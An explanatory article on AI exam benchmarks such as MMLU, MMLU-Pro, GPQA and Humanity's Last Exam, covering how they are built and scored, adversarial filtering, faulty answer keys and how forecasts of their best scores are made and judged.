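# Multitask exam benchmarks for AI and forecasts of their best scores

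## What a multitask exam benchmark is and how its best score is forecast

A multitask exam benchmark is a fixed set of questions from many school, college and professional subjects, with an answer key and a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare AI models. The best known is MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects released in 2020. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) followed in 2025 with 2,500 much harder questions. A model's score, or accuracy, is the share of questions it answers correctly. The state-of-the-art accuracy is the highest credible score that any model has reached by a given date. Since 2021, forecasters have tried to predict this figure a year or more ahead, and many of their predictions can now be compared with the results.

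Broad exams were developed because models had begun to outscore people on earlier tests. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), from 2018, combined nine tasks in understanding English, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), Nangia and Bowman measured how much room models had left to improve by giving the tasks to non-experts with only brief instructions and 20 examples to learn from. They averaged 87.1. The best model stood at 83.9 in late May 2019. By early July another had reached 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder replacement with eight tasks.

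The replacement, SuperGLUE, also soon became of little use for measuring further progress. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reported a score of 88.9, against a human score of 89.8. In December 2020 a Microsoft model reached 89.9, according to *DeBERTa* (2020). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that passing the human average did not mean passing people on every task. People still did better than the Microsoft model on five of the eight tasks.

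Its designers had also excluded specialized material, such as medical notes and scientific papers, because they wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) noted in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that models learned from all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but existing tests covered almost none of that knowledge. Their benchmark, MMLU, covers law, medicine, physics, history and several dozen other subjects that people have to study.

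### How a language model takes an exam

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. To test a model, testers give it a text containing the question, called the prompt, and look at what it produces next. Hendrycks and colleagues began each prompt with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about the subject, then gave the question and its four options, and ended with the word "Answer:". They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and counted the most probable letter as its answer. A correct letter earned the mark regardless of how the model arrived at it. One of their sample questions says that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and asks how many daps equal 42 baps. The answer is 40, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps and 70 yaps equal 40 daps. GPT-3,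 OpenAI's largest model at the time, correctly answered C, the letter for 40.

Testers often put a few solved questions before the real one, which is called few-shot prompting. A test with no solved examples is called zero-shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes both from fine-tuning, in which developers change the model's internal weights by training it further on examples of the task. Few-shot examples don't change the weights. They only show the model, within that one prompt, what form of answer the tester wants. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with five examples per subject and about 37.7% with none. Fine-tuning could raise scores further. UnifiedQA, a model with less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, had been fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets and scored 48.9%, the best result in the MMLU paper.

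In these tests GPT-3 had to answer with a letter immediately, without first writing out any reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much this can lower a model's accuracy. When the solved examples it was given included written reasoning, the model wrote out its own reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when the examples give only answers, but when they include reasoning it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

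On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, prompting models to write out their reasoning before answering more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT models and Google's largest PaLM models. It barely helped or even lowered accuracy on single-step problems, and it did not help small models. Two control experiments suggest that the written steps themselves caused the improvement. Accuracy stayed about the same as without reasoning when the prompt led the model to print a row of dots instead, or to give its reasoning after the answer. This matters for forecasts because a better way of prompting can raise the best score on an exam without a new model.

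Long written answers are harder to mark, however. If testers can see a model's probabilities, they can still compare the options directly. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but relies on generated text for closed models, whose probabilities are not accessible. When the options are phrases instead of letters, an option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long options look unlikely merely because they are long. For example, an option with two tokens at 0.5 each has a probability of 0.25, while one with four tokens at 0.6 each has a probability of only 0.13, even though its average per token is higher. Many testers therefore compare the per-token averages.

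When a model responds in generated text, a person or program has to find the answer in it. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, lists two tools for this on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. One is a text-matching pattern that picks out the chosen letter, and the other is a second language model that checks whether two answers are equivalent. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) also uses a second model for MMLU, and instructs it to extract the letter without trying to solve the question and to record no answer if the choice is unclear. HLE needs a model as judge because about three quarters of its questions ask for a short exact answer. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had each model write an explanation, an answer and a confidence level. OpenAI's o3-mini then compared the answer with the key, accepting equivalent forms and small numerical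 differences.

Testers must also decide whether the model may use tools, such as web search or running code, during the exam. Phan and colleagues tested models without tools and chose their questions accordingly. When a model answered a question correctly only with web search, the organizers checked the question by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. Their reviewers also marked down questions that were difficult only because they required a large calculation. A score with tools measures the model and its tools together, so it is not directly comparable to a score without them.

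### Accuracy and chance

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. On a multiple-choice exam some of those answers will be lucky. With four options, random guessing gets 25% right on average, and this is the chance level. A simple correction rescales accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect paper as 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

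For GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU this gives (0.439 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.189 / 0.75, or about 25%.

The formula assumes that a model has the right answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, and solving for *k* gives the corrected score. Under this assumption, GPT-3 had the answer to about a quarter of the questions and got the other 19 points or so by luck. Real models don't fit the assumption exactly. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, and then picked at random between the others, would score 50%. The correction turns that into 33%, even though the model could not narrow any question down to one answer.

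Chance matters much less on HLE. Only 24% of its questions are multiple choice, and those have at least five options, so blind guessing earns at most 0.24 × 0.20, or just under 5%. Some early models scored even lower, including GPT-4o at 2.7%. The organizers had accepted questions largely because existing models got them wrong, which pushed those models' scores down. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

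### Forecasting a best score

A forecast could be a single number, but a single number does not show how sure the forecaster is. Forecasters therefore often give a probability distribution, which states how likely each possible result is. Take an invented exam on which the best model now scores 50%, and a forecaster who expects the following for the best score a year from now:

| Best score in a year | Probability | Probability of this range or a lower one |
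|---|---|---|
| 50–55% | 10% | 10% |
| 55–60% | 25% | 35% |
| 60–65% | 30% | 65% |
| 65–70% | 20% | 85% |
| 70–75% | 10% | 95% |
| 75–80% | 5% | 100% |

The median is the score that the result is equally likely to fall above or below. Here it is 62.5%, if the probability is spread evenly within each range. The 95th percentile is 75%, because the forecaster sees a 95% chance of a result at or below that score. If the best score turns out to be 72%, it falls at the 89th percentile of the forecast. That result would be surprising, because the forecaster gave only an 11% chance to anything higher, but the forecaster had not ruled it out.

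The resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance for settling the question, determine whether 72% counts as the result. They need to specify which version of the exam counts, whose reports are credible, the exact deadline, and whether models may use tools or train on similar questions. These details can change how a forecast is judged. If the 72% came from a model with web search and the best score without search was 66%, a rule against tools would move the result from the 89th percentile of the forecast to the 69th.

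One result cannot show whether a forecaster's probabilities are any good, since events with an 11% chance do happen. Over many forecasts one can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About half of all results should fall above a calibrated forecaster's medians, and about one in twenty above the 95th percentiles. The results need to be reasonably independent for this to work. One strong new model can beat expectations on several exams at once, and it would be a mistake to count that as several separate failures of forecasting. (Researchers apply the same idea to the models' own answers. The first models to take HLE were badly overconfident, with calibration errors above 70% on an exam where none of them scored above 14%.)

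A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number. The oldest in common use is the Brier score, which applies to yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The invented forecaster gave a 15% chance that the best score would exceed 70%. It did, so the forecast's Brier score is (0.15 − 1)², or about 0.72. If it had not, the Brier score would have been about 0.02.

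The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes there is a 15% chance of a score above 70%, and reports it, expects a penalty of 0.1275. Reporting 0% raises the expected penalty to 0.15, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, gives the linear score as an example of a rule that lacks this property. The linear score equals the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. Under that rule, the same forecaster could raise the expected score from 0.745 to 0.85 by reporting 0% instead of 15%. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019) calls such misreporting hedging and treats preventing it as the purpose of a proper rule.

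Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review two other proper rules that suit forecasts of a quantity. The logarithmic score, which penalizes overconfidence heavily, is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecaster gave to the actual result. For the ranges in the table, the penalty is 2.3 for the 10% on 70–75%. A forecaster who had put only 0.1% there would get 6.9, and one who had put nothing there would get an infinite penalty.

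The continuous ranked probability score gives credit for being close, because it adds up the Brier penalties for every possible threshold, not just 70%. The forecast in the table gets a penalty of about 6.0 percentage points for a result of 72%, and would have got 1.6 for a result exactly at its median. A forecast that put all its probability on 62.5% would get a penalty of 9.5 points for the 72% result, the full distance between the two.

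Of the forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters did better, even with unlimited data. A ranking of forecasters therefore depends partly on the scoring rule.

### Predictable scores and meaningful scores

The record of exam scores and forecasts bears on whether the scores were predictable and, separately, on whether they measure what people care about, such as the ability to do useful work or research. Forecasters might predict scores very well on an exam that tests nothing important. A jump that nobody expected might come from a real gain in ability, or from test questions that had leaked into the training data.

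Doubts about what broad benchmarks measure predate most of the forecasts. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticized the use of GLUE and SuperGLUE, each a particular collection of English tasks, as general markers of progress. Phan and colleagues make a narrower claim for HLE, that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers but not, by itself, that a model could do research on its own.

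High scores can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group. Much of that drop is expected, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed only about 89% of the time. Still, the lower figure is more relevant to someone who needs a model to get a routine task right every time.

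## How the exams are built, from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Hendrycks and colleagues took most of MMLU from material written for people. Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use in graduate admissions, or for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others came from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. This was a practical way to cover 57 subjects, but a model could answer many of the questions from memory, and some questions had faulty answers. Each later exam was built to fix one or more of MMLU's weaknesses.

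### MMLU

Of the 57 subjects, 25 have a level in their name. One is elementary (mathematics), 14 are high school subjects, six are college subjects, and four are professional (law, medicine, accounting and psychology). The other 32 range from astronomy and formal logic to marketing, nutrition and US foreign policy. The same field can appear at two levels, with questions from different exams. The high school psychology questions resemble those on the American Advanced Placement exam, while professional psychology draws on practice questions for the psychologists' licensing exam.

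The professional questions can be long. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign warning trespassers to proceed at their own risk, drives up to a house, and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The model has to decide whether the salesman can recover damages and why, since each option pairs a verdict with a different explanation.

Hendrycks and colleagues divided the questions into three sets. The development set has five questions per subject, which serve as the solved examples in few-shot prompts. The validation set, with 1,540 questions, is for adjusting a model's settings. The score comes from the test set of 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in each subject. There is no large training set, which was unusual at the time. The designers argued that people learn law mainly by reading about it, not by working through thousands of exam questions,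 and that models should do the same. (Fewer than 5,000 questions from the American multistate bar exam were available anyway.)

GPT-3's accuracy often stayed about the same when the testers changed the question format. UnifiedQA was more sensitive and lost several percentage points when they left out a marker that normally ended its input.

Testers can combine results from MMLU's 57 subjects into one score in two ways. They can pool all the questions, which gives larger subjects more weight, or average the 57 subject accuracies. Hendrycks and colleagues pooled the questions. The two methods can give very different scores. If a model got 30% of 1,500 law questions and 70% of 100 astronomy questions right, its pooled score would be 32.5% (520 out of 1,600), but the average of its two subject scores would be 50%. MMLU's subjects are similarly uneven in size. When *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues,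 2024) regrouped MMLU's questions into 14 fields, it counted 1,763 in law and only 145 in engineering. Anyone forecasting an MMLU score therefore needs to know which method the forecast will be judged by.

Only the lower of MMLU's two human baselines comes from people taking the exam. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, got 34.5% right, or about 13% after correcting for guessing. GPT-3's raw score in 2020 was nine percentage points higher than theirs.

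The higher baseline, 89.8% for experts, is an estimate. Where results for the original exams were available, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th percentile score, which was around 87% for the medical licensing exam. For the other exams they made "an educated guess". The figure describes an imaginary panel with a top candidate in every subject, and no single person could be expected to match it. Because it rests partly on guesses, it is too imprecise to place a model scoring 91% above the experts and one scoring 88% below them.

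The first results were low and very uneven:

| Subjects | GPT-3 | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 40.8% | 45.6% |
| Social science | 50.4% | 56.6% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| Other (including medicine and business) | 48.8% | 54.6% |
| All questions | 43.9% | 48.9% |

These figures are for the largest version of GPT-3. The three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing. The largest version did best on US foreign policy, with 69%, and worst on college chemistry, with 26%. Nine of its ten weakest subjects involved mathematics or calculation.

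Unlike a student, GPT-3 also scored higher in college medicine (47.4%) and college mathematics (35.0%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%). Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it picked up facts more easily than procedures. When they prompted it with the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, it correctly spelled out parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on, but it answered 3 when given (1 + 1) × 2.

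Accuracy was close to chance in professional law and moral scenarios (how most people would judge everyday conduct), and calculation does not explain these poor results. This worried the designers, who thought future systems would need to understand what is legal and what people consider wrong. To raise the law score of a smaller model, RoBERTa, they fine-tuned it on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it reached 32.8%. Training it on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases before fine-tuning raised the score to 36.1%. They concluded that additional training on relevant text might not be enough, and were unsure whether larger models would solve the problem.

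### MMLU-Pro

By early 2024 most of the leading models scored 86% or 87% on MMLU, so their scores no longer distinguished them. Wang and colleagues suggested several reasons. With only three wrong options per question, models could find the answer by shortcuts. Most questions tested knowledge and needed little reasoning. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key or could not be answered, which limited the score a model could reach.

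MMLU-Pro first removed easy questions from MMLU. It tested eight small open-weight models on MMLU and dropped every question that more than four answered correctly. This removed 5,886 of the 13,937 questions, including 60% of those in business but only 16% of those in mathematics.

They then added problems from a website of worked science exercises and from two existing collections, one on applying theorems and one from college science exams. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, shortened the worked solutions into answers and wrote wrong options, bringing most questions up to ten options. Because a model's "wrong" options are sometimes right, the team had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro look for such options and human experts check the ones it found. The experts identified 1,953 such options in the questions taken from MMLU alone.

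Because the experts removed these options, 17% of the final 12,032 questions have fewer than ten. The average is 9.47, so random guessing would score about 11%. The scoring program searches the model's written answer for a letter using one text pattern, then a second if the first fails. If both fail, it picks an option at random, so a model that doesn't follow the required format still earns a few points by chance.

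The new exam separated the models better and gave more weight to reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested several models on both exams, with and without a chain of thought:

| Model | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | MMLU-Pro, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
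| Gemma 7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

Writing out its reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 on MMLU. The same step lowered the MMLU scores of the two small models. When both wrote out their reasoning, GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by about two points on MMLU and about nine on MMLU-Pro.

The lower scores on MMLU-Pro could come from harder questions or from fewer lucky guesses. Correcting for guessing roughly separates the two. GPT-4o's scores with reasoning become 85% on MMLU and 69% on MMLU-Pro, so the gap stays at about 16 points and blind luck explains almost none of it. For Llama 3 8B, the gap shrinks from 27 points to 23, so luck explains a small part. However, the correction probably understates the effect of the extra options, since they also make it harder to find the answer by ruling out the others.

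MMLU-Pro scores also depend less on the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts. A model's MMLU score typically varied by 4 to 5 points across them, and in one case by almost 11. MMLU-Pro scores typically varied by about 2 points, and by 3.7 at most. Sensitivity to wording matters when two models are a point or two apart, as the leaders on MMLU were.

Experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. GPT-4o was still weak in law, answering 51% of the questions correctly. Wang and colleagues published no score for people, so nobody knows how GPT-4o's 72.6% on MMLU-Pro compares with what a student or a professional would get.

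### GPQA

MMLU-Pro shares a weakness with MMLU, because many of its questions came from websites that anyone could look up. David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 new four-option questions for it, aiming for ones that a web search would not answer.

To find out whether they had succeeded, the designers had two groups answer the questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite having full use of the web and spending an average of over 30 minutes on each question. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 53% and 12%, so the outsiders gained rather little from searching.

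The experts' score of 65% is partly due to flawed questions. Without the questions they recognized as flawed in hindsight, their accuracy was 74%. GPQA's human scores are still much more reliable than MMLU's estimate of 89.8%, because they come from people who answered the questions.

Most testers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders answered wrongly. The answer key is more likely to be right for these questions, since two experts reached the same answer independently. But the selection also makes it hard to apply human scores from the full question set to Diamond. The checking experts scored 100% on Diamond by definition. A new expert would presumably score lower than that, but higher than the 65% experts scored before the selection, because it removed questions that experts got wrong.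 It also lowered the outsiders' score by removing questions that most of them got right.

Human scores on the full GPQA exam often appear next to model scores on Diamond, its 198-question subset. Artificial Analysis' results page, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, gives the full exam's figures, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, when it describes Diamond. A model that scores 75% on Diamond has therefore not clearly beaten the experts. GPT-4 scored 39% when the exam came out, and by 2026 the best model on the Artificial Analysis page had scored 96.3%, so the comparison now matters less for the leading models.

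### Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA is hard but covers only three sciences in a few hundred questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, wanted an exam as broad as MMLU and harder than GPQA. They invited experts worldwide to submit questions for HLE, and nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries had questions accepted. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made contributors co-authors of the paper.

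Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, and physics and the humanities 9% each. About one question in seven includes an image that the model has to interpret. Some questions test extremely specific knowledge. One asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail, and another asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription. Reviewers could also accept a handful of questions on films or television if they were difficult enough.

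Contributors had to test each question on existing models before submitting it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, reports that the organizers recorded over 70,000 attempts and that the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly. Those questions went to human reviewers, who narrowed them to 6,000 candidates. The 2,500 public questions and a private set came from these candidates.

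The reviewers had graduate degrees in the field they were reviewing. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, with scores from 0 (discard) to 5, and the contributor could improve it in response. In the second round, the organizers and the most careful reviewers from the first round chose the final questions. Phan and colleagues point out that models may get a question wrong even if it doesn't test advanced knowledge, and the second-round scale assigned a low score to easy questions that models happened to get wrong.

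However, the organizers expected each review to take only three to five minutes, and did not ask reviewers to confirm an answer if doing so would take longer. An expert can often judge in that time whether a question is clear and suitably advanced, but checking the answer to a research-level problem usually takes longer. Later audits found many disputed answers.

The organizers removed the easily searchable questions only after the release. The leading models' scores hardly changed, which suggests that those questions had little effect on the first results.

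Anyone can download the public questions, so a developer might train a model on them, deliberately or not. The private set helps detect this, since a much higher score on the public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty would be suspicious. Late contributions gave the organizers enough questions for a second private set.

HLE has no human baseline, so there is no known score at which a model reaches the human level. Phan and colleagues describe the models' low scores as a gap between models and experts, but they did not have a group of experts sit the exam. Each contributor could presumably answer their own questions, but no one could answer questions in over 100 subjects. An expert baseline would need a panel of specialists, like the one imagined for MMLU, and its score would depend heavily on how closely each specialist's field matched the question. A topologist, for example,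 may know little about the kind of category theory a question uses.

### What adversarial filtering does to the first scores

Keeping only the questions that current models get wrong is called adversarial filtering. For HLE it worked as follows:

1. A contributor entered a question and its answer on the organizers' website.
2. Several leading models tried to answer it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and two further OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, tried the ones without images.
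3. GPT-4o compared their answers with the contributor's.
4. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess.
5. Questions that passed went to the human reviewers.

Contributors could revise a question that failed. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to change details such as the number of answer options.

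This has an obvious benefit. An exam on which every model already scores 80% leaves little room to measure improvement. But it also pushes the starting scores towards zero, whatever the models can do. An invented example shows how this can make later progress look faster. Suppose experts write 1,000 short-answer questions. An existing model always answers 300 of them correctly, never answers another 300 correctly, and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 400. The designers let it try each question once and keep the ones it gets wrong:

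| Type of question | Written | Kept | Expected correct on a second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Right half the time | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Never right | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |

The model would have scored about 50% on all 1,000 questions. The designers kept only the 500 it got wrong, so its initial score on those is 0%. When it takes the finished exam, it is expected to score 20% even though it has not changed, because it missed 200 of those questions through bad luck and on average gets half of them right the second time.

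In general, let *p* be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The chance that the question survives the filter is 1 − *p*, so the expected score on the finished exam is

average of *p*(1 − *p*) / average of (1 − *p*)

In the example this is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. A stricter filter reduces the effect of luck. If three independent tries all had to fail, only 50 of the 400 uncertain questions would remain, along with the 300 hard ones, and the expected score would fall to 25 out of 350, or about 7%.

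Suppose a better model answers all 400 of the uncertain questions and 100 of the hard ones correctly. It would score 80% on the original 1,000 questions, 30 points more than the old model. On the 500 filtered questions it would get 300 right, or 60%, which is 40 points more than the old model scored on its second try. The gain is larger on the filtered set because the filter removed questions that both models could answer. Comparing the new model's 60% with the 0% from the filtering stage would show a rise of 60 points. Of these, 20 come from luck on the second try, and the other 40 correspond to 30 points on the unfiltered questions.

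All four of the models that tried every question during HLE's filtering still got some right on the finished exam: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers and to guessing on the multiple-choice questions. A difference in settings may have helped o1, because the testers minimized the randomness of the other models but could not change o1's setting.

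Two models that took no part in the filtering also scored low, even though the questions had not been selected for their particular mistakes. Grok 2, from xAI, scored 3.0%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, released after the exam, scored 7.8%. Models seem to have failed on much the same questions, so it made little difference whether a model had been part of the filter. On this evidence, luck on a second try and a change of model add a few points at most. They could explain most of a rise from 3% to 7%, but not a score like GPT-5's 25.3%.

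The second effect, the larger share of difficult questions, is harder to rule out. Only about one in five of the 70,000 attempts produced a question that passed, though some attempts may have been versions of the same question. In most of the others, at least one model presumably found the answer. If HLE had included everything the experts tried, the models of 2024 would have started far above 8%, and later models would have had much less room to improve. HLE's first scores are therefore a poor measure of how often those models could answer an expert's question, because the questions that models had answered correctly were removed.

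The strength of the filter also helps explain why scores on the exams started at different levels. MMLU had no filter of this kind. MMLU-Pro used small models, which removed questions that almost any model could answer easily but left many that GPT-4o could answer, and it initially scored 72.6%. GPQA Diamond selected questions by people's answers, and GPT-4 initially scored 39%. HLE used the best models available, which initially scored below 10%. A forecaster who compares early gains on HLE and MMLU is therefore comparing exams whose questions were selected very differently.

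### AA-Omniscience

Like MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, HLE does not deduct points for wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that HLE also gives no credit for "I don't know". Guessing when unsure can therefore raise a model's score but not lower it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced an exam from Artificial Analysis that deducts points for wrong answers.

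It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the unclear ones. For example, it revised a question asking which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to specify the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The designers also tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were difficult, so this exam's low starting scores were also partly by design. Models answer without tools and are told in the prompt that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong.

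A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the answers into four groups: correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). The score, called the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The score runs from −100 to 100. A model that answers no questions scores 0, as does one that answers every question and gets half wrong. If a model has a probability *q* of being right and is otherwise wrong, answering adds *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, points on average. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when *q* is above 50%. On an exam that counts only correct answers, it does so whenever *q* is above zero.

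The rule changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But when GPT-5 did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining to answer. Its wrong answers covered about 49% of all questions, which gives an index of around −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of only 36%, but it declined to answer more often and had the best index, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score for declining every question.

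Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one. A model would then gain by answering whenever it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. They also warn that questions written by GPT-5 could favor models from the same family. They published only 10% of the questions to limit leaks into training data. They compared the models only with each other, so AA-Omniscience, like HLE and MMLU-Pro, has no human baseline.

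## Wrong answer keys, leaked questions and sampling error

Some of the answer keys are wrong, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer. It can also score higher than it should if the questions were in its training data. On a short exam, a lead of two or three points may be due to chance. These problems mattered little when the best models scored 40% on MMLU, but they matter a great deal when forecasting whether a score will pass 90%.

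### Faulty questions in MMLU

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option was the one marked correct in the answer key. They looked up the question's original source where possible. From the results, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error.

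The errors are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had an error, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. The overall error rate was over 20% in logical fallacies and college chemistry, and over 10% in professional law, formal logic and several others. Many errors came from careless copying. In some chemistry questions that ran over several lines, part of the question had become option A and the real option D had disappeared. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include. One formal logic question has (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as the correct answer and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as a wrong one, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

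The experts did not always agree about what counts as an error. Three of them checked five of the worst subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a question had an error, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology, so the 57% figure for virology is uncertain.

Leaving out the faulty questions changed the ranking of models within subjects. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology. But only about 43 virology questions remained, so its score of 93% was only one question better than the 91% scored by the models ranked fifth.

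GPT-4 scored 91% on all the human sexuality questions but 43% on the sound ones. Wrong keys probably don't explain this drop, because faulty questions would have to make up 84% of the subject even if GPT-4 had earned a mark for every one. A difference in how testers prompted the model or read its answers is a more likely cause.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's reviewers had only a few minutes per question and did not have to confirm the answers. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology answers against published papers. It used its own AI literature-search agent and independent experts to check the 321 questions without images, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. Peer-reviewed papers contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other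 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

The organizers replied with lower figures. Phan and colleagues estimated from two audits of 300 questions that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public exam. They found about 18% disagreement in biology, chemistry and health, and said this would have been 25% with only one reviewer per question.

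The number of reviewers matters because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose 15% of the answer keys are wrong, and a reviewer spots 90% of those but also rejects 10% of the correct keys. The reviewer will flag 13.5% of all questions correctly and another 8.5% by mistake, for a total of 22%. A second reviewer can catch many of the mistaken flags. The number of reviewers could therefore explain part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, but FutureHouse also used a different standard, comparing the answers with published papers.

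In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately. Several leading models also tried each question repeatedly, which showed where they kept disagreeing with the key. Alibaba's own experts made the final decisions and accepted 668 questions unchanged. For the flawed questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them to produce 1,143 revised questions. The team could not settle the other 689, often because that would have required unstated assumptions or more specialized knowledge.

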